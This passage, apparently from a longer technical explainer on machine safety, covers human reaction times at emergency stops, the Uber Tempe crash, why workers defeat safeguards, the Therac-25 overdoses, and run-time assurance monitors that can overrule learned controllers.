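A humanoid robot's cut-off timer starts only when someone presses the button. Before that, a person has to notice a problem and act, which takes time and sometimes doesn't happen. Engineers can treat this person as another component of the emergency stop, with a delay and a probability of failure on demand.

Suppose an operator fails to press the button in one emergency out of ten. The single-channel circuit calculated earlier fails on demand with a probability of 0.0044, so the stop as a whole fails with a probability of

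1 − 0.9 × 0.9956 ≈ 0.104

A second channel in the circuit lowers this only to about 0.100. The one in ten is an illustration, because data on how often people fail to use stop buttons are much poorer than data on how often relays fail.

### Noticing, interpreting, deciding and moving

If a welding arm drops when it should move left, the operator has to notice the movement, realise that it is wrong, decide to stop the robot and move a hand to the button. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) treats the first two steps as perception and adds the times for decision and movement. The robot then needs time to react and brake, which *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) includes in the total.

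People can perceive a signal quickly when they know what to expect. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* gives average reaction times of 250 milliseconds to something seen, 170 to a sound and 150 to a touch.

For the hand movement, Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, which relates the time to the distance D and the size S of the target:

t = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

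where k is about 0.07 to 0.12 s. For a 4 cm button 30 cm away, t is between 0.21 and 0.36 s. Doubling the distance adds only about a tenth of a second, so a button within arm's reach costs little time wherever it is.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how long people take to move a hand to a stop button and press it. The study was done for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace safety. Twelve men watched a robot and hit a stop button on a pendant when the robot malfunctioned. The hand movement took 0.11 to 0.17 s on average, depending on the button's size and position, and was fastest with large buttons on the front of the pendant. The timer started only when the hand began to move, so these figures leave out the time the men needed to notice the fault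 and decide to press the button.

### How far does the arm travel?

Helander and colleagues measured the whole delay in a pilot experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move repeatedly to a target and back. In each trial, 3 of the 20 to 30 movements went past the target, and the men had to hit a button when they saw this.

In *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, Helander and Karwan (1987) describe a harder Japanese test with eleven people, most of them students. The participants pressed a pendant button that should have raised the robot arm, but the arm came towards them, and they had to let go of the button to stop it.

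| Test | Arm speed | Time to respond | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot experiment, average | 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| Pilot experiment, average | 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | 7.5 cm |
| Pilot experiment, average | 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |
| Japanese test, average | 14 cm/s | 0.53 s | 7 cm |
| Japanese test, slow response | 14 cm/s | 1.42 s | 20 cm |

In the pilot experiment, people responded sooner to a faster arm because its overrun was easier to see, so when the speed tripled, the distance less than doubled. The last row is the average from the Japanese test plus two standard deviations, to allow for slow responses. A technician programming a robot may have their face 20 to 30 cm from it, so the Japanese safety association recommended a speed limit of 14 cm/s.

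The American and international standards set a speed limit of 25 cm/s, which is still the usual limit in manual mode. Helander and Karwan call that figure "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm would travel 36 cm during a response time of 1.42 s, far enough to hit the technician's face.

*Study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers under more varied conditions. The robot arm travelled further before they responded when they had a demanding task, the light was very dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm/s for robots without dead-man switches when people are nearby. Letting go of a dead-man switch, or of one of the enabling devices described earlier, takes less time than reaching for a button.

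These experiments probably overstate how well people perform. The volunteers were watching for a fault, expected several within minutes, and in some cases had practised, whereas a factory worker may go years before seeing one. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of human performance around robots.

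### When people misread the robot

Reaction time matters only if the person notices the movement. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that technicians absorbed in their work may not notice it. It reports that 145 of 170 cases involved an unexpected start, uncontrolled movement, or a robot or connected machine that nobody had stopped.

A motionless robot can be misleading too. Helander and Karwan list five reasons why an arm may stand still, including a pause in the program, a malfunction and the end of the job, and operators have trouble telling them apart. In experiments by the Japanese researcher Mitsuo Nagamachi, students judged it completely safe to pick up a part from under an arm that had paused for three or four seconds. Nagamachi thought this would be unsafe in real life.

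Nagamachi also asked students to stand as close as they safely could to an approaching arm. When the arm moved at 46 cm/s, they kept a median distance of 19.5 cm, which it would cover in 0.42 s. At 14 cm/s they kept only 1.3 cm, which it would cover in 0.09 s, too soon for anyone to react. So a slow robot loses part of its safety advantage if people come closer to it.

Advance warning helps. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people assembled parts with a robot, with and without a headset that showed what the robot was about to do. With the headset, the robot surprised them less often and they had fewer collisions, and at least half finished without any.

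Much of the newer research measures how safe people feel, not how quickly they stop a robot. In NIOSH's *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a simulated arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but speed affected their behaviour less than these ratings. Virtual reality lets researchers stage dangerous movements safely, and *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication* notes that people find sudden movements threatening even in simulation. But participants can't touch the robot and know it can't injure them.

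### What a false stop costs the operator

Someone who notices a strange movement may still hesitate. Helander and colleagues describe this choice with signal detection theory, in which a person acts once the evidence of danger passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on how common real danger is and on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that a strange movement is dangerous, F the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed danger, the operator should press when the evidence is at least

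β = (1 − p)/p × F/M

times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

Suppose 1 strange movement in 100 is dangerous, and missing a dangerous one means a loss of 1,000 units. For the table, suppose also that the evidence follows one bell curve for dangerous movements and another for harmless ones, with averages three standard deviations apart.

| Cost of a false stop | Threshold β | Dangerous movements missed | Safe movements stopped |
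|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |

The operator is equally observant in all three rows, but misses about 20 times as many dangers when a false stop is a hundred times as bad. Real people adjust their thresholds less than the theory predicts, so the effect on them would be smaller. Helander and Karwan warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push the threshold too high. A worker may also dread having to explain the stop or scrap an expensive part.

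*Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost* describes a laboratory experiment on this problem. Nine men aged 20 to 30 had to stop a slow robot when it moved unexpectedly, and the experimenters recorded how often the men failed to respond and how far the arm travelled. But volunteers have no production target or supervisor to worry about, so such an experiment is a weak guide to how much these pressures matter at work.

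*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes similar hesitation in workshops where professional dancers improvised with robot arms. Each arm had a person whose only job was to watch and press the emergency stop if needed. When a gripper bumped a dancer's back, the person at the button looked distressed and held a hand over it, but did not press it because the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose.

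Another time, someone played a recorded movement on the wrong robot while a dancer was resting beside it. Over about ten seconds, people in the room exchanged glances and one made a worried noise, but nobody spoke. The arm then swung towards the dancer's legs, and the person at the button pressed it about two seconds later and said "sorry". She said afterwards that she hadn't been sure she had pressed it properly, and that she had worried more about spoiling the dancer's fun.

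These are only two incidents, in an unusual setting where contact with the robot was part of the work. But she felt a need to apologise even though she had no production target to meet and had her hand ready over the button.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives most of the times below. Smart Cities Dive gives the time when the system recognised the emergency, and *Blind Spot* gives the time of the alert.

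| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 s | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car alerted the operator and began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |
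| 0 s | The car hit the woman at 63 km/h |

The car was travelling at 71 km/h and was more than 100 m away when it first detected her. A driver who took 1.5 s to react and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 58 m to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking at a phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that the phone was playing a video.

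The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the same route. The NTSB considers prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that nearly always works. Complacency is different from the decline in vigilance that affects people who keep watching. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and one in four in the second. A more reliable car gives its operator less reason to watch and less practice at taking over.

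Uber's design choices made the operator's attention more important. The developers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s². Otherwise, it only slowed gently and sounded an alert, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

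With brakes that responded instantly, braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have slowed the car to about 17 km/h, while braking after the delay, with 0.2 s left, would have slowed it only to about 57 km/h. Real brakes take time to build up force, but the comparison shows how much the one-second delay mattered. To avoid false stops, the developers had relied on a person who had not been told that the car was delaying its braking.

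Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune. A second person might have noticed the phone, but two people in a reliable car can both become complacent, so they are not independent channels. Afterwards, Uber began leaving the Volvo's safety systems on during automated driving and programmed its own system to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

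### Finding and reaching the button

Helander and Karwan visited a factory where two models of welding robot from the same manufacturer had teach pendants with very different layouts, which confused the operators. The keys on one pendant also gave no tactile feedback, so it was hard to tell whether a press had worked. In a Swedish study of 15 robot accidents, pressing the wrong control was a common cause. Under pressure, a person is likely to reach for where the button is on the machine they know best.

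At the same factory, the most frequent dangerous task was cleaning the welding tip, which an operator did about 30 times a day. The robot was stationary but still switched on, and the operator could not reach the emergency stop while cleaning.

A person pinned by a robot may be unable to reach any button. In July 1984, a worker at a Michigan die-casting plant found a colleague trapped between the back of a robot and a steel pole. The trapped man died five days later. An emergency stop can help in such a case only if the victim has a free hand and a button within reach, or if someone else is watching.

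### What to leave to the person

A robot arm 40 cm from someone's face reaches it in 1.6 s at 25 cm/s and in 0.2 s at 2 m/s. The person has a reasonable chance of stopping the arm at the slower speed, but almost none at the faster one. Fast hazards need automatic safeguards, such as light curtains, speed limits and emergency braking. Rocket ranges moved the decision to terminate a flight to an onboard system for the same reason.

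The button is for dangers that nobody has programmed the machine to recognise. In the dance workshop, the robot correctly played back a recording meant for the other arm. The people in the room could see the mistake because they knew what was supposed to happen and where the dancer was sitting.

An automatic system that needs human supervision should alert its supervisor as soon as it becomes uncertain, preferably by sound or vibration, since people react to these sooner than to visual signals. Benford and colleagues suggest that people practise pressing the button so they know how it feels. It is best to practise with the machine moving slowly, to reduce wear on its brakes.

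Employers also have to keep false stops from causing trouble for the workers who make them. ISO's rule that operators need not weigh the effects of pressing the button is addressed to designers, and a supervisor can undo it by complaining about lost output. The inquiry that ISO calls for before a reset should look for what seemed wrong with the machine, without asking the operator to justify the stop. If false stops are frequent, the employer can make restarting quicker or the robot's movements easier to predict. If every stop causes them trouble, workers have a reason to hesitate before pressing the button and to disable the safeguards that stop the machine automatically.

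## Why do workers bypass safeguards?

Workers sometimes keep a machine running by disabling the safeguard that would stop it. Safety specialists call this defeating a safeguard. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) defines it as bypassing a safeguard or making it ineffective, by any method, so that a machine runs without the necessary protection or in a way its manufacturer did not intend.

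A worker might bypass a safeguard by bridging a door switch, removing a light barrier, or fitting a spare copy of the part that signals to the switch that the door is closed. A second channel in the switch does little against the spare part, which can close both contacts correctly, so the safety relay detects no fault. Using the wrong operating mode can also be a bypass. Some machine tools have a mode that lets a specialist watch the cutting with few safeguards active, and DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) treats using it for any other job as defeating the safeguards.

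### A death in Kentucky

At 1:51 a.m. on 9 January 2023, a security camera filmed a man setting up a hydraulic press at a brake-parts factory in Kentucky, according to the Kentucky FACE Program's *Press Operator Killed by Ejected Fragment* (2025). He raised the press's interlocked front door and wedged a rag inside so that the interlock switch stayed pressed in. After adjusting the tools, he stepped back to the control panel, about half a metre away, and ran the press in single-stroke mode. When a brittle steel pin broke under the pressure, a fragment hit him in the neck, and he bled to death beside the press.

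An emergency stop could not have helped, because nobody can react to a flying fragment. The closed door might have stopped it.

The man had worked there for about seven years, and his employer had trained him on this press within the past year. The company had rules against bypassing safeguards and a disciplinary system to enforce them. State officials found that "operators of the press" had broken these rules, which suggests that others had too.

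Afterwards the company moved the switch several feet higher and rewired it. The investigators report that the press now won't run with the door open, even if something holds the switch in, but they don't explain how this works. A single switch gives the same signal whether a door or a rag is pressing it, so the circuit would need a second source of information, such as another sensor. The company also fitted a thick steel guard that moves with the press and helps to deflect fragments. This may be the most valuable change, because it offers some protection even when the door is open.

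The investigators also recommend more training, although the man had already received some. They do not discuss whether he could have set up the press properly with the door closed.

### How common is defeating?

Accident statistics rarely record whether someone had defeated a safeguard, so researchers have had to ask people. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reported the views of safety experts in Germany. The full report, published by DGUV's predecessor, lists 940 questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. Inspectors visiting metalworking companies also filled in a longer questionnaire about each of 202 cases of defeated safeguards that they found or that staff pointed out.

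The study is best known for its 37% figure, but official accounts differ on what the figure measures. A DGUV press release says that safeguards are defeated on at least 37% of "all stationary industrial machines". In the full report, respondents estimated that just under 37% of the safeguards on machines were permanently or temporarily defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) confirms the second reading, reporting that 14% of protective equipment was permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. The 37% is therefore a share of safeguards, and it applies to metalworking, where the researchers recruited their respondents.

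The difference is large. Suppose every machine has three safeguards and people defeat 37% of them at random. The share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard is then

1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75%

If people instead defeat all three safeguards on some machines and none on the others, the share is only 37%.

In a newer survey, IFA did ask about machines. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people answered, most of them safety professionals. Their average estimate, reported in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, was that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards. This included 17.2% on which people defeated safeguards only for certain tasks and then restored them. On another 10%, the safeguards stayed defeated, which also endangers people who don't know about it.

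| Group | Estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal companies | 39.6% |
| Energy, textile, electrical and media companies | 23.6% |
| Chemical companies | 22.4% |
| Companies with fewer than 50 employees | 37.1% |
| Large companies | 23.1% |

These are estimates, and nobody inspected the machines to check them. IFA recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so those who already cared about the problem were probably more likely to answer, which could make the figures too high. But safety officers may miss bypasses that workers undo before each visit, which would make the figures too low.

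The two studies don't show a trend either, because one counted safeguards and the other counted machines. The older figure of 37% is higher than the newer survey's 27.2%, which would suggest a decline in defeating, but lower than its 39.6% for wood and metal companies, which would suggest an increase. In the newer survey, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the past ten years and 18.5% believed it had become more common, but this too is only opinion.

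The number of injuries is even less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives an estimate of about 10,000 a year in Germany. In Britain, a small study, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that both managers and workers considered it normal to defeat interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools.

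### What workers gain

According to the German researchers, workers bypass safeguards mainly because doing so has advantages. People rarely bypass a safeguard that doesn't get in their way, but they are tempted when it makes a job slower, harder or impossible. In the 2006 study, 43% of the reasons given concerned time: working faster, coping with time pressure or producing more.

This explanation fits the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents said that people most often do so to find and clear faults, 52.1% named set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. In these jobs a worker often has to watch a moving part closely, and a closed door blocks the view. The type of safeguard matters too. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 14.9% said this of devices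 such as light barriers, which a worker doesn't have to open and close.

Some machines offer no safe way to do the job. In the 2006 study, this was true of about 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated safeguards for automatic operation or set-up. Many of the machines in the 202 cases were fairly new, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. About half had the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

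Safeguards were also easy to defeat. It took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything special. Workers could quickly undo the change in 90% of cases, but in 69% of cases where they had defeated a safeguard for one particular task, it was still defeated when the machine returned to automatic operation.

The danger of bypassing a safeguard is hard to learn from experience. Suppose a jam takes three minutes to clear with the door switch working and one minute with it bypassed. An operator who clears 15 jams a shift saves half an hour by bypassing it. If doing so leads to one injury per 100,000 jams, an operator who works 220 shifts a year clears 3,300 jams and can expect an injury about once in 30 years. An inspector responsible for a thousand such operators would see about 33 injuries a year.

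This may explain why inspectors and operators judged the same machines differently. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near misses had happened on the 202 machines, though the defeated safeguards did not cause all of them.

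### When managers know

In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 16.9% were certain there had been no such case. The 2006 study found that companies tolerated the defeating of safeguards in almost 60% of the cases it examined, and that in about 14% the machine operators even expected it.

Respondents who reported tolerance by managers also reported more defeating and more accidents.

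| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers do not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as evidence that managers have an immense influence. They probably have some, since a worker who sees a supervisor walk past a bridged switch learns that bridging switches is acceptable. But the survey can't show how much. Some machines may be impossible to set up without defeating a safeguard, which would explain both why workers do it and why managers tolerate it. Some respondents also looked after several companies. A consultant with twenty clients is more likely than someone in a single company to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident, even if the two were unrelated.

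Manufacturers can set a bad example too. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, most often while installing or testing a machine. In 19 of the 202 cases from 2006, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguards, and in ten the machine came with a means of doing so, such as a code or a key.

### Measuring the temptation

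IFA developed an assessment matrix that lets a designer or buyer look for these incentives in advance. It covers each safeguard separately and lists every task in the machine's life. For each task, someone who knows the machine answers whether the selected operating mode permits it and whether it is possible without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive is high and the assessment of that task ends there.

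If both answers are yes, the person imagines that the safeguard isn't there and rates each possible advantage as 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear. The incentive is low if every rating is 0, and present if there is at least one plus.

When setting up the large lathe from the earlier sections, a technician has to bring the cutting tool up to a slowly turning workpiece while watching the gap between them. The table gives invented ratings for the guard door switch on three versions of the lathe.

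| | Door with a window too small to see the gap | Door with a large window | Set-up mode that allows an open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mode permit the task? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it possible without defeating? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faster work | Not rated | ++ | 0 |
| Better view | Not rated | + | 0 |
| Easier movement | Not rated | + | 0 |
| Incentive to defeat | High | Present | Low |

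In the third version, the technician can open the door, but the spindle turns only slowly and only while the technician holds an enabling device. Defeating the door switch would bring no advantage for this task. If the permitted speed were too slow for the work, the technician would mark "faster work" with a plus, and the incentive would return.

If workers have a high incentive to defeat a safeguard for one task, such as a yearly repair, its overall result is high, even if the incentive is low for nine other tasks. The assessor must not average the results across tasks, because a worker who defeats the safeguard for the repair may never restore it. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* states that a machine is unsafe if workers have a high incentive to defeat its safeguards, and that nobody may operate it.

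The matrix can't predict whether anyone will defeat the safeguard, because that also depends on the people and on what the company tolerates. It is crude, since one slight advantage gives the same result as several clear ones. *ISO 14119*, the international standard on interlocks, uses the same procedure, according to IFA's *A new app* (2018), which describes a version for phones and tablets. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a more detailed tool with 72 possible incentives. Its testers found that the incentives could vary enormously between activities, but some were hard to rate because they had so little to do with the activity.

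### Making defeating unnecessary, then difficult

The third edition of ISO 14119 appeared in September 2024. Under a 2021 ISO draft of the standard, designers first reduce the motivation to defeat an interlock, then take additional measures to make it harder to defeat.

The most important step is to provide a safe operating mode for every task, including set-up, fault-finding and repair. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, recommends a good view of the work and a way to interrupt production without losing much time or material. If workers have to reach in often, a light curtain may suit them better than a door. A more reliable machine jams less, so workers have less reason to open it.

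Designers can then make the switch harder to bypass. A coded switch responds only to its own matching part on the door, so a part from another machine won't work. Someone could still unscrew the matching part and leave it in the switch, so designers should fix it permanently to the door. Switch manufacturers supply single-use screws for this, but DGUV reports that machine builders usually don't use them. Mounting the switch out of sight or out of reach also helps.

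In some interlocks, a worker has to unlock the door with the key from the power switch, and that key only comes out when the power is off. A worker with a copy could open the door while the power is on, so the standard also covers how to code keys and control their duplication.

The control system can also run a plausibility check, which compares a safeguard's signals with what the machine is doing. If the lathe's operator has to open the door to remove each finished part, but the controller counts ten parts without the door switch opening, the switch has probably been defeated. A worker could get round this by operating the switch by hand after every part, but that would use up some of the time saved by the bypass. The check has to suit the machine, because the same rule would cause spurious trips on a lathe that feeds itself new material and normally runs all day with its door closed.

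Making a safeguard harder to defeat works badly if workers still have a strong reason to defeat it. If a technician can't set up a machine with the door closed, a door switch that is harder to defeat only delays the bypass. Some obstacles are still needed when workers have little to gain, because DGUV warns that people may defeat a safeguard for even a small advantage if it takes almost no effort.

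### Blame the worker or redesign the machine?

IFA also asked its respondents which measures do most to prevent defeating. They could choose several.

| Measure | Who takes it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that recognise people or controls that detect defeating | Manufacturer | 72.4% |
| A clear commitment by management | Employer | 66.9% |
| Safeguards that are harder to defeat | Manufacturer | 53.5% |
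| Tougher action by management after incidents | Employer | 48.8% |
| More regular safety instruction | Employer | 43.8% |
| Safeguards that are easier to use | Manufacturer | 41.5% |
| Covering the topic when briefing people on a machine | Employer | 36.8% |
| Machines that need less maintenance | Manufacturer | 29.3% |

More respondents chose tougher action than easier safeguards, which is surprising if inconvenience is the main cause of bypassing. Most respondents work in occupational safety and don't run the machines. Still, those who wrote their own suggestions for manufacturers most often asked them to remove the reasons for defeating safeguards. The operators interviewed for the 2006 study also asked for changes to the machines, such as a better view of the work or an additional operating mode. When asked what their companies should do, however, they most often mentioned training.

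Some arguments favor discipline. A worker who leaves a door switch bridged endangers colleagues who trust it, and German law requires workers to use safeguards properly and report defects. If someone defeats a safeguard despite having little incentive to, the machine's design is not to blame. Redesign is also slow, since a company may keep a machine for 20 or 30 years. Stefan Otto, the IFA expert who ran the survey, told EUROGIP that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

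But a technician who has to set up a machine that won't run with its door open can only break the rule or leave the work undone, and punishment doesn't change that. Workers can quickly undo most bypasses, so the threat of punishment may also teach them to hide what they did. The Kentucky factory had rules, training and a disciplinary system, and an operator still defeated its interlock with a rag.

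Employers and managers can also be held responsible for bypassed safeguards. After a fatal accident in Germany on a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier had been removed, a court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the removal. Staff from maintenance and production management were fined too. In Wisconsin, a lathe operator died in 2016 after the spindle caught him while he was polishing a part by hand. OSHA alleged that his employer had allowed the lathe to run with its interlocks bypassed, according to EHS Today.

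DGUV advises companies that discover a defeated safeguard to restore it at once, then talk to the people involved about why it was defeated, without looking for someone to blame. If the cause is a missing operating mode or a poor view, the company should fix that before turning to strict enforcement. Enforcement is fairer and more likely to work once people can do the job safely.

These conversations also give manufacturers information they would otherwise lack. DGUV describes a vicious circle in which companies tolerate workers defeating safeguards as long as nobody gets hurt, so the manufacturer hears no complaints and builds the next machine the same way. Buyers can break this circle by asking operators to assess a machine before ordering it, but in 22.6% of the survey responses, companies did not consider defeating when they bought machines. For machines already in use, a company can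 sometimes add the missing set-up mode. A substantial modification could give the company the legal duties of a manufacturer, but under German rules, adding the mode doesn't usually count as one if it lowers the risk.

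## Can software or a learned model be trusted with the stop?

The press operator in Kentucky defeated an interlock with a rag. A manufacturer can also leave the interlock out and rely on software instead, as Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did with the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

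### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat a patient with electrons directly or fire the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which reach deeper. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the X-ray current came on while the turntable was set for electrons, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

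In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software had already begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes throughout that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray settings. Another part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.

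The machine shut down after a moment, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating that the dose had been too low. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed a key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggest he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same fault gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then practised the correction with the operator until he could type it fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

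The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The independent circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the bug was only a nuisance.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL had left out any remaining programming errors and noted that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but did not justify the figure. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1987, a different bug caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The eventual repairs included a circuit that shuts off the beam independently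 of the software.

### Failures that are present from the first day

AECL was right that software does not wear out. A program fails because of a mistake that was in it from the start but has no effect until a particular input triggers it, such as a correction typed within eight seconds. Engineers call this a systematic failure, unlike the random failure of a worn contact.

A second copy of the program gives no protection against such a mistake, because both copies respond to the same input in the same way. In the earlier two-channel formula, β, the share of failures with a common cause, becomes 100%, so the result is the same as for one channel. If two teams write different programs from the same requirements, both programs will contain any mistake in those requirements. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from wrong or missing requirements, not from coding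 errors.

For software, the IEC 61508 standard therefore requires evidence that the developers worked in a way that prevents and catches mistakes, rather than a failure rate. They write down the safety requirements, trace each one through the design and code to a test, restrict themselves to well-understood programming methods, and have other people check the work. Higher safety integrity levels require stricter methods.

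Testing alone would take too long. To show fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour at 95% confidence, a program would have to run without such a failure for

3/10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

or about 340 years. The hours would also have to resemble real use, and any change to the program could make them irrelevant.

The lesson about independent hardware has been only partly learned. Leveson reports in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

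### What changes with a learned model

Suppose a neural network has to stop a robot when a person appears on camera. Its developers can't write a requirement that defines "person" in terms of pixels, so they train the network on thousands of labelled pictures. A reviewer then has no line of code to compare with a requirement. The pictures act as the specification, and if none of them shows someone crouching under a tarpaulin, the specification has a gap that is hard to notice.

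The network's errors also depend on what is in the image. The person under the tarpaulin looks much the same in every image, so a network that misses them once may keep missing them for as long as they stay there. Suppose the network misses people in 1% of test images, and the camera takes 30 images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive images, a third of a second, would be 10⁻²⁰. Because they aren't independent, the 1% average gives little idea of how often such runs of misses will happen.

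Finally, retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere. Adding pictures of crouching people may fix the network's failure to recognise them but make it worse at recognising people in white overalls. With ordinary software, developers can often show which parts a change affects and retest only those, but they may have to repeat every test on a retrained network.

### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

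The usual answer is to leave the complex controller unverified and add a simpler safety channel that can overrule it and stop the machine independently. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has a monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch between the backup and the advanced controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), Simplex keeps a process under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

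The wider term is run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies it to aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe region therefore includes only positions and speeds from which the car can still stop in time.

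Suppose a learned controller is driving a warehouse vehicle towards a wall at 4 m/s, and the backup can brake at 4 m/s². Every 0.1 s, the monitor predicts where the next command would take the vehicle and whether it could still stop before the wall from there. If it could, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise, the backup brakes.

| Distance to the wall | Command | Distance 0.1 s later | Braking distance from there | Result |
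|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.09 m | 2.21 m | Backup brakes |
| 2.50 m | Hold 4 m/s | 2.10 m | 2.00 m | Command passes |
| 2.10 m | Hold 4 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.00 m | Backup brakes |

In the last row, the vehicle stops 10 cm from the wall if the brakes respond instantly. A real design would add a margin for brake delay. If a monitor triggered the brakes only when the wall was half a metre away, the vehicle would hit it at about 3.5 m/s.

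The monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the safety channel again when the controller changes, which removes much of the problem with retraining.

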